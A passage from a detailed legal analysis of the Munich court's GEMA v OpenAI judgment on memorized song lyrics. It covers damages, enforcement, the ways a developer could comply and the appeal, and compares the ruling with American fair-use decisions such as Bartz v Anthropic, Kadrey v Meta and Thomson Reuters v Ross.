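OpenAI must give GEMA an orderly account of its revenue and of how often and how extensively it used the lyrics. The account from OpenAI's American company starts on 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and the account from its Irish company starts on 14 December 2023, when that company took over the service in Europe.

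The judges saw no sign that this would take too much work. Counting the answers may still be difficult, because OpenAI would probably have to search its saved conversations. The order also asks what OpenAI earned from the infringing acts, but the judges said "revenue" means all of the defendants' revenue. Subscribers pay one fee for everything ChatGPT does, and no identifiable part of that fee can be attributed to "Bochum".

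GEMA needs this information to calculate its damages. The court therefore declared OpenAI liable for all past and future damage from the infringements without naming an amount. Under German law, GEMA can claim its own loss, OpenAI's profit from the infringement, or the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed on. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI might have to pay hundreds of thousands of euros, but that estimate does not come from the judgment. If the licence fee were one cent per answer, OpenAI would have to give out the lyrics 20 million times to owe €200,000, though GEMA could also claim for the copies in the models.

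The only sum the judgment awards GEMA is €4,620.70 plus interest. It is easy to mistake for the damages, but it reimburses GEMA for its lawyers' warning letter of November 2024. German lawyers' fees for such a letter depend on the value of the dispute. At a value of €480,000 the statutory base fee is €3,539, which the lawyers could multiply by 1.3 before adding €20 for expenses:

$$1.3 \times 3{,}539 + 20 = 4{,}620.70$$

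GEMA had asked for €5,049.70, based on a value of €600,000. The judges deducted €120,000, a fifth of that value, for the unsuccessful personality claims. The court costs are split in the same proportion, with GEMA paying 20% and OpenAI 80%.

Once the judgment is final, GEMA will have six weeks to publish the orders against OpenAI in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper based in Munich. The notice will fill a quarter of page 3 of the business section, and OpenAI will pay for it. The judges allowed the notice because the ruling matters to authors beyond this dispute.

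### Enforcement before the appeal ends

A German claimant can usually enforce a judgment while an appeal is pending, which is called provisional enforcement. The claimant normally has to post security first, for example through a bank guarantee, so that the defendant can recover its losses if it wins the appeal. LG München I set a separate security amount for each part of the judgment.

| What GEMA wants to enforce | Security |
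|---|---|
| Model injunction | €200,000 |
| Output injunction | €200,000 |
| Disclosure | €40,000 |
| Newspaper notice | €20,000 |
| Warning-letter costs and court costs | 110% of the sum GEMA collects |

(The security for the newspaper notice is puzzling, since GEMA may publish it only after the judgment is final, when security is no longer necessary.)

OpenAI wanted the security to reflect its income in Germany because, it argued, the model injunction would force it to shut down its German operations. It claimed lost profits for the roughly 18 months it expected to wait for an appeal hearing, plus the time the appeal court would need to decide. The judges answered that OpenAI had a duty to limit its losses and could claim lost profits for six months at most, since it had said it could train a new model in that time. Even for those six months, OpenAI had offered only a flat percentage of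 its gross margin on subscriptions. It had submitted no evidence and had not explained whether it had deducted the costs it would save.

These amounts are small for a dispute about ChatGPT, but enforcing the injunctions is risky for GEMA. If a claimant enforces a judgment that is later overturned on appeal, German law requires the claimant to pay for the resulting harm, even if the claimant was not at fault. The security does not cap that liability, and a few weeks without ChatGPT in Germany could cost OpenAI far more than €200,000. OpenAI can also ask the appeal court to suspend enforcement. Enforcing only the disclosure order would be cheaper and less risky, and would give GEMA the figures it needs for negotiations.

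### Why the judges found negligence

GEMA did not need to prove fault to obtain the injunctions, but it did for damages. Negligence also mattered because OpenAI wanted to pay compensation instead of stopping the infringement. Section 100 UrhG allows this if the infringer acted without intent or negligence and stopping would cause it disproportionately great harm.

The judges held that anyone using protected works must check carefully whether the use is lawful. They found that OpenAI had known since the 2021 study of GPT-2 that its models could memorize training data. A co-author worked for OpenAI when the study appeared, and the researchers who later extracted text from GPT-3.5 told OpenAI before they published.

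This evidence shows that OpenAI could foresee the problem, which is enough for negligence, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew the nine lyrics were in GPT-4. After the warning letter of November 2024, OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem with these songs.

The finding is more debatable on the law, which the judges conceded was unsettled. But a mistake about the law excuses an infringer only if a careful person would have had no reason to expect the courts to disagree. The ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit is not an excuse, and OpenAI had not claimed that it took legal advice.

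Under this strict standard, a company that relies on a reasonable but untested reading of the law must pay damages if that reading turns out to be wrong. A more lenient standard would be worse for authors, because a developer could use their works without paying damages until a high court ruled, which may take many years.

### Proportionality and the six-month grace period

OpenAI argued that the injunctions were disproportionate because the lyrics were a tiny part of what people use ChatGPT for and a shutdown in Germany would harm education, research and the economy. German patent law expressly lets a court refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The Copyright Act has a similar rule for the destruction and recall of copies, but none for injunctions. The judges left open whether the same principle could apply to copyright injunctions, because they found no such hardship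 here.

The judges reasoned that every injunction is a burden, and that harm to third parties counts only indirectly. Other companies offer language models, so people in Germany would still have access to models that do not infringe copyright or operate under licences. OpenAI had pointed out that the lyrics were already free to read online, but the judges knew of no rule that lets one person use a work without permission because somebody else has done so.

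The argument about other providers is the least convincing of these. Ahmed and colleagues recovered copyrighted text from all four commercial chatbots they tested, which came from different companies. If rightsholders obtained similar orders against every developer, users might not have a non-infringing model to switch to. OpenAI's ability to take a licence is a better reason to call the injunction proportionate, because a licence would let the company continue its service.

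The judges also refused OpenAI's request for a grace period (*Aufbrauchfrist*) of at least six months to develop a solution. OpenAI had known about the infringements at least since the warning letter, more than a year before the judgment. With a training time of six months, it could already have replaced the model.

That reasoning can be reconciled with the judges' statement that researchers have no complete way to keep memorized text out of a model's answers. OpenAI only had to keep nine known lyrics out of its next model, which is much easier than preventing all memorization. The refusal would be harder to defend if GEMA had sued over its whole repertoire.

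### Six ways to comply

The judges mentioned two ways to comply: training a new model and taking a licence. *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, also suggests internal guidelines that restrict outputs and filters that block reproductions, but gives no evidence of how well they work. The table applies the court's reasoning to six options.

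| Measure | Does it satisfy the model injunction? | Does it satisfy the output injunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | No | Mostly, if it also catches short and altered passages |
| Deduplicating the training data | Not reliably, and only for a new model | Not reliably |
| Unlearning | Only if nobody can recover the lyrics any more | Only if the lyrics no longer appear |
| Retraining without the lyrics | Yes, if no copies remain in the data | Yes, unless the chatbot finds them online |
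| Removing the model from German servers | Probably | Only if users in Germany lose access too |
| Licence from GEMA | Yes | Yes |

### Why a filter alone is not enough

An output filter compares the chatbot's generated answer with a list of protected texts and blocks the answer if too many words match. Under the judges' reasoning, a filter would not satisfy the injunction covering the model, because training has already created an infringing copy by fixing the lyrics in the parameters. The filter only makes that copy harder to perceive, and the judges said that a work can still be a copy if it is difficult to make perceptible.

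OpenAI could reply that a lyric is no longer perceptible if a filter keeps every user from seeing it. That might persuade a court with a narrower view of perceptibility than the Munich judges. But the argument has a weakness even on the narrower view, because OpenAI could still run the model without the filter and read the lyric.

To comply with the output injunction, a filter has to catch short matches. If it used the researchers' usual minimum of 50 tokens, it would miss the passages from "36 Grad" and "Männer", both of which the judges held to be infringing. OpenAI could set a much lower limit because it has only nine lyrics to check, but the filter would then also block some lawful quotations, such as those in a review of one of the songs.

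Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for protected texts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such safeguards stop ordinary requests better than deliberate attempts to get around them. Newer versions of ChatGPT reportedly refuse to output any of the nine lyrics, but Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

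Fine-tuning can bring back suppressed text too, as the longest matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* show. A refusal hides the text without removing it.

Even a very good filter will sometimes fail on a service as large as ChatGPT. If users asked for the nine lyrics 100,000 times a year and the filter stopped 99.9% of the answers, 100 answers would still contain the lyrics. A court is very unlikely to treat each one as a separate breach and impose the maximum fine, for a total of €25 million, because a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution may not be at fault. OpenAI would have to document those precautions and respond quickly to reported failures.

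### Changing the training data or the model

GEMA suggested in court that OpenAI could train a model on data from which it had effectively removed duplicates. This should help because repetition promotes memorization. But deduplication usually leaves one copy of each text, and a developer that knows which nine texts it must avoid has no reason to keep any. Software that looks for identical pages will also miss many variants. One website may print "Über den Wolken" with guitar chords between the lines, and another may use different punctuation. In its answer for "Es schneit", ChatGPT spelled one word of the chorus three ways.

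Deduplication also does nothing for a model that already exists. Unlearning is an attempt to stop such a model from producing a particular text without retraining it from scratch. OpenAI called this impossible, but other researchers have made limited progress. *ParaPO*, for instance, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer paraphrases over the original wording of memorized passages. This lowered a measure of regurgitation in creative writing from 17.3 to 12.9. Earlier unlearning methods lowered it only to 16.9, because they had little effect outside the texts they targeted.

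That limitation matters less for this judgment, since the nine lyrics would be the target. The harder problem is proving that the lyrics are gone. Suppose a model gives each of the 40 tokens in a chorus a probability of 99%, and unlearning reduces it to 80%. The chance of getting the exact chorus falls from 67% to

$$0.8^{40} \approx 0.00013$$

or about 1 in 7,500. A tester who asked the chatbot a hundred times would probably never see it and might conclude that the model had forgotten the song. Yet the chorus would still be trillions of times more likely than unfamiliar text of the same length. Since the judges set no threshold, a developer should measure the probabilities directly and compare them with those for similar songs that the model has never seen.

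Retraining without the lyrics is the option with the strongest evidence, which comes from tests on books published after a model's training had ended. A model cannot memorize a text if its training data did not include that text in any form.

Keeping lyrics out of the training data is difficult because famous passages can reach a model from many sources, as they probably did with Phi 4. Lines from "Männer" may appear in interviews, reviews and forum posts as well as on lyrics sites. The published judgment prints passages from four of the songs, so a developer that collects German court decisions for its next model could reintroduce them. Text written by an older model can also reintroduce lyrics. The developer would have to search the data for short, altered fragments as well as complete lyrics, and test the finished model before releasing it.

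A chatbot can return the lyrics through web search even if its model has not memorized them. GEMA's exhibits did not involve web search, so OpenAI could argue that such answers differ in substance from the exhibits and fall outside the injunction, but a careful developer would still keep the output filter.

The effort also grows with the number of works. Removing nine songs is manageable, but GEMA represents a huge repertoire, and many other rightsholders could make the same demand. A developer could not keep up by retraining for six months after every successful claim, so it would have to remove works in bulk before training or license them.

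### Withdrawing the model or taking a licence

OpenAI could also remove the affected models from its servers in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the court's order as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The order contains no such limit, but this reading makes sense because German copyright law covers copying in Germany.

GEMA did not ask the court to order the destruction of the models, but leaving an unused model file on a German server would still be risky for OpenAI. OpenAI might argue that the file breaks no order because nobody is making a new copy. However, German courts often read an order to stop an infringement as also requiring the infringer to end its continuing effects, and running the model requires copying its parameters into memory.

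Moving the model to another country would not satisfy the output injunction as long as ChatGPT still gave the lyrics to users in Germany. OpenAI would also have to block those users from the model or filter the lyrics from its output. If it moved the model to Ireland, GEMA could also try to sue there, where the same EU concept of reproduction applies.

The court issued an injunction against OpenAI even though the company had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany before the judgment. German courts presume that someone who has infringed a right once will do so again, and the infringer can normally rebut this only by signing an unconditional promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty. OpenAI had not signed one.

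A licence is the only option in the table that satisfies both injunctions without changes to the technology, because both apply only to uses without GEMA's consent. GEMA says in a document about its lawsuits that it wants a fair share for authors, so it is probably willing to negotiate. Klos thinks OpenAI would probably have to accept a GEMA licence if the ruling stands.

Disagreement over the price could still delay an agreement, since GEMA's published terms for generative AI do not cover these lyrics. Under German law on collecting societies, a user who cannot agree on a fee with the society can generally pay the undisputed part, deposit the rest and use the works in the meantime. It is less clear whether this applies to the rights GEMA acquired through special agreements for nine songs.

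A licence would not settle damages for earlier use unless the contract covered them. It would also cover only works for which GEMA holds the necessary rights, so the developer would still need filters and clean training data for other works.

A developer that received an order like this one could sensibly block the lyrics in answers at once, take the affected model off German servers until it has a licence or a replacement, and then exclude the lyrics from its next training run. A company that releases new models frequently could afford this much more easily than a small firm that depends on an open-weight model somebody else trained. The small firm cannot retrain the model and may have to buy a licence or switch to a different model.

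### The appeal

OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich (6 U 3662/25 e) in early December 2025, according to Hitz's *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (2026). Hersey and Westphal reported the appeal on 10 December in *OpenAI challenges AI copyright ruling in Germany that backed rightsholders* (2025).

Two days later, Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, reported the first signs of OpenAI's grounds for appeal, which are likely to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. OpenAI also stressed the consequences for Germany and the EU of a ruling that its earlier models are copies of their training data. After the judgment, it had already called for clarity at a European level, so it may ask the appeal court to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

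OpenAI told the court that the model injunction would force it to stop operating in Germany. But on the day of the judgment, its spokesperson told Euronews that the decision "does not impact the millions of people, businesses, and developers in Germany" who use its technology. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI expected GEMA not to enforce the injunction, or expected to win the appeal before GEMA enforced it. Still, the public statement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the injunction would be a disproportionate hardship.

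OpenAI's 18-month estimate would put the hearing around May 2027, with a decision some time later. On 31 July 2026, *KI-Urteil* reported that the appeal was still pending. Hogan Lovells' case summary also lists it as pending and mentions neither a hearing date nor any enforcement by GEMA.

The appeal court could uphold one injunction and overturn the other. If it decided that the parameters contain no copy of the lyrics but that OpenAI is still responsible for ChatGPT's answers, a reliable filter would be enough. If it upheld the model injunction, OpenAI would need a licence or a model without the lyrics, at least for use in Germany.

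## How American courts have judged AI training

Lemley and Cooper note that no American court has yet had to decide whether a trained model itself contains a copy of a work. American rulings mostly concern an earlier step, when a developer copies whole works into its training data. Developers generally admit this copying and defend it as fair use.

### The four fair-use factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

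1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value

The defendant has to prove fair use, and the judge weighs the four factors together. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a different purpose or character from the original. Google's scanning of library books is the standard example, because people use the resulting search tool to find books, not to read them. Under the fourth factor, judges mainly ask whether the use replaces the original in its market.

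A German judge applies a closed list of exceptions with fixed conditions. A developer who fails to meet one condition of the text and data mining exception cannot rely on it, however useful the product may be. Under fair use, copying an entire work for profit counts against the defendant but does not necessarily defeat the defense. Section 107 also has no opt-out provision, so an American rightsholder cannot defeat the defense just by adding an opt-out to a robots.txt file. Courts can apply fair use to technology that no legislature foresaw, but developers often learn what it permits only after being sued.

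The fair use test applies to each use separately. If an American court had to judge the copying of "Über den Wolken", the second factor would favor Reinhard Mey because a lyric is a creative work, and the third would favor him because the developer copied all of it. The developer would need to win on purpose and market effect. It might do so for the training copy, since a general chatbot has many purposes unrelated to the song. An answer that gives a fan the lyrics would be much harder to defend, because licensed lyrics sites do the same.

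### Bartz v Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. According to *Order on Fair Use* (Alsup, 2025), Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It knew both collections were pirated. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on selected books.

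On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on three uses of books (summary reproduced in Sookman, 2025). He found that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each digital file merely replaced a paper copy. He ruled that building a permanent library from pirated books was not fair use.

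In deciding the motion, Alsup assumed the authors were right that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of their books and could recite them almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed filters between its models and its users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that they would have had a different case if it had. Petersen (2025), a lawyer at Kilpatrick Townsend, lists the lack of such output among the findings on which the ruling rests.

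The authors argued that Claude would harm the market for their work by producing an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well could have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition. He also held that the authors had no right to a market in training licences.

He was much stricter about piracy. In a passage reprinted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI lawsuits, he suggested that pirating a book is infringement even if the developer immediately trains on the file and then discards it. He did not need to apply that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), he distinguished the Google Books cases because libraries of authorized copies already existed in those cases.

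Anthropic then settled with a class of authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, leaving only the pirated library for trial. The sum is therefore weak evidence of the price of a training licence, though Mills calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

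### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, ruled for the developer too in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta had tried to license books but gave up after running into logistical problems, according to Midpage's case summary. It instead took the books from shadow libraries, which offer pirated copies for free.

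The authors could present little output as evidence, because even adversarial prompts had recovered only short snippets of their books. This may be partly because Meta had, according to a summary on Mondaq, given its models further training to stop them from memorizing and returning certain texts.

Chhabria found the training highly transformative. Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that the authors suing Meta therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", as quoted in Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. The snippets were too short to replace a book. The fee argument was circular, because authors are entitled to a fee for training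 only if training without one is unlawful.

Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could have succeeded. Under this theory, a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies a protected sentence. According to Publishers Weekly, he thought this might not hurt famous writers but could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from finding readers. The plaintiffs had not raised the theory in their complaint and offered no meaningful evidence for it. He expected future plaintiffs with better evidence to win often.

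Chhabria therefore rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren (Ballard Spahr, 2025). On the facts he has the better argument, since schoolchildren can't write books at the speed and volume of a language model, and the fourth fair use factor concerns effects on the market. The more serious objection to dilution is a legal one, that copyright normally doesn't protect an author against a new book that takes none of the author's expression. GEMA's claim doesn't depend on this dispute, because an answer containing the chorus of "Über den Wolken" competes with the lyric by copying it.

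The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, whereas Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use. A claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks remained open because neither side had asked for a ruling on it. Chhabria's decision on training binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and neither judge's view binds other courts.

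### Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, taking many of the questions from headnotes and adding passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages to return. It showed users only text from public court opinions, not the headnotes.

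Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defense in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026. Its ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor:

- **Purpose.** Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best".
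- **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favored Ross.
- **Amount.** Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed.
- **Market.** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

(The 0.08% would be about 22,000 headnotes. The 2,243 in the ruling are only 0.008%.)

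Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that are not under copyright. It used the headnotes because that was easier, and the court held that this did not justify copying them, though necessity would have.

An American claimant can therefore defeat a fair use defense without showing that the product returned any of the copied text. It is unclear how much this helps against a chatbot, because the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and Ross's system generated no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

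*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the Third Circuit's ruling a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

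The same appeals court had been more favorable to fair use in April 2026, in a case that did not involve AI training. It held that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, probably made fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the court accepted that UpCodes served a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and found that the standards body had failed to prove that the site took over its market. The court ruled against Ross even though Ross's output was not verbatim.

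### The lyrics case against Anthropic

The closest American parallel to GEMA's suit is *Concord v Anthropic*. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over both the training of Claude and the lyrics in its answers. Some of their example prompts simply requested a named song, as GEMA's did. Another requested a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude produced words from Don McLean's "American Pie", which the prompt had not mentioned.

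The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, and the parties settled the half of the request that concerned output. Under the agreement, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against returning lyrics, apply them to new models, and respond when the publishers reported failures. The agreement applied while the case continued and did not decide whether anything was unlawful. In March 2025 Lee refused to forbid training on the lyrics in the meantime, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and the scope of their request was unclear.

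In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the motion covers 499 songs, and that the publishers argue the training and the outputs are separate infringements and neither is fair use.

Anthropic answered that it had trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that this was fair use. It also argued that users, not Anthropic, cause any output of lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). OpenAI made the same argument in Munich and lost. The argument is weakest for a prompt like the one about Buddy Holly, because a user who never asked for "American Pie" can hardly have chosen to copy it.

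Anthropic had also said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers argued that this defeats the defense, since a company that doesn't need a work has no good reason to copy it (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that it had collected the lyrics only as a byproduct (filing summarized in PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026).

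The two sides measure necessity differently. No single song is necessary to a language model, and the same is true of almost every other page in the training data. If Lee asks about each work separately, Anthropic will struggle to justify using any of them, but if she asks about the collection as a whole, the publishers will struggle to show that their songs should have been left out. The Ross appeal gives the publishers some help, though it does not bind a court in California. Ross also had a free substitute for the headnotes, while there may be none for the whole web.

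Lee heard the case on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as open to Anthropic's defense of training. She said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

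A complete lyric, a few genuine lines in an invented song and an original song in a similar style raise different legal questions. The Munich judges treated answers that mixed genuine lines with invented ones as copying. An American court might excuse some of those answers, although a failed attempt to recite "Männer" is harder to defend than a new song that a user asked Claude to build from old ones.

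The publishers have a second suit against Anthropic, for $3 billion, over sheet music and songbooks (Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*). In early November 2026 a judge dismissed their claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The dismissal did not settle fair use, and Lee had apparently not ruled on that question in the older case over 499 songs by early December.

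### The litigation against OpenAI

OpenAI faces the same question in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of cases that includes suits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In 2025 he allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims that some of the models' outputs were too similar to their works. Another American judge had earlier rejected the much broader theory that every output of a model infringes the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper cite both lines of decisions. Claimants in these courts have to point to particular outputs, as GEMA did.

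In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft argue that models learn from works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying for products that compete with their own.

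The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Several of the outside briefs attack the theory of market dilution. The US Justice Department supports the developers and told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The motions were still pending in mid-November.

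### The Copyright Office on model weights

The US Copyright Office has taken a position closer to the Munich court's. Its report on AI training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, says that a model's weights can be fixed copies of a work. This depends on whether the model has kept a substantial amount of the work's protected expression, not just on whether it was trained on the work.

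Lemley and Cooper point out that the Copyright Office cited no case for its view on fixation. Courts may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it. The report does not directly conflict with the Justice Department's brief. As Lemley and Cooper note, a judge could agree with the Office that a model contains a copy and still find that fair use excuses it.

### The two systems compared

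| | Munich judgment (not final) | American decisions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model a copy of a text it has memorized? | Yes, if the text is recoverable | Undecided; the Copyright Office says it can be |
| May developers train on protected works? | In principle, unless the rightsholder has opted out, but no memorized work may remain in the model | Yes in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, no in *Ross* |
| What does regurgitation prove? | That the model contains a copy and that the answer infringes | That the answer may infringe; it can also weaken the defense of training |
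| Who is liable for the answers? | The provider, at least after simple prompts | Undecided for lyrics |
| What follows from infringement? | Injunctions, disclosure and damages | Damages, often a fixed range per work; injunctions at the judge's discretion |

American courts decide who is liable for a chatbot's answers by asking whose deliberate act made the copy. Haviv and colleagues quote *CoStar v LoopNet*, a 2004 appeals decision, which held that owning a machine that others use for illegal copying is not enough to make the owner liable. This resembles the German test of control over the act, but American precedents give providers more support for their defense.

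The remedies differ more clearly. An American judge who finds infringement does not automatically grant an injunction. The claimant has to show, among other things, that money would be inadequate, and the judge considers the hardship to both sides and the public interest. OpenAI's arguments about harm to German schools and businesses would therefore have been more relevant in an American court.

Money can be a much greater threat there. If a work was registered in time, its owner can choose statutory damages without proving a loss. For $n$ works, the total $D$ normally lies between

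$$750\,n \;\le\; D \;\le\; 30{,}000\,n$$

in dollars, and a court can raise the upper limit to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. For nine lyrics, even the highest award would be $1.35 million. For 20,000 songs it would be $3 billion, which matches the sum in the publishers' second suit against Anthropic. German law offers no comparable award per work.

### Differences of law and differences of evidence

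The Munich and California rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. GEMA had screenshots of ChatGPT reciting lyrics in answer to simple questions. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing output, and those in *Kadrey* had only snippets. The choice of plaintiffs also mattered. Richard Kadrey wrote *Sandman Slim*, which Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized. If the case had involved the first Harry Potter book, Judge Chhabria would have faced a much stronger claim about regurgitation.

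But Alsup's approach and the Munich court's would conflict even with better evidence. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models could recite the authors' books and still found the training to be fair use, partly because filters kept the text from users. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the memorized copy infringes even if a filter blocks every answer. Alsup did not decide, however, whether a model's weights are legally a copy.

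European law may be more permissive than American law in some cases. The text and data mining exception does not depend on whether the developer is building a competing product, which was the main problem for Ross. A European company might be allowed to do what Ross did if it lawfully obtained headnotes whose owner had not opted out, analyzed them and left none of their wording in its model. In practice, a service like Westlaw would opt out. The exception requires lawful access, however, so a developer that downloaded pirated books in Germany could not use Chhabria's argument that the later training justified the download.

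If GEMA had brought its evidence to an American court, it would probably have had a strong claim over the longer answers. Its claim over the 15 words from "Männer" would have been weaker, since American courts generally require substantial similarity between the works and could also consider fair use. The outcome for training is much harder to predict. A judge could follow Alsup and treat the answers as a wrong separate from the training, or see them as evidence that the training served partly to deliver lyrics, as the publishers argue against Anthropic.
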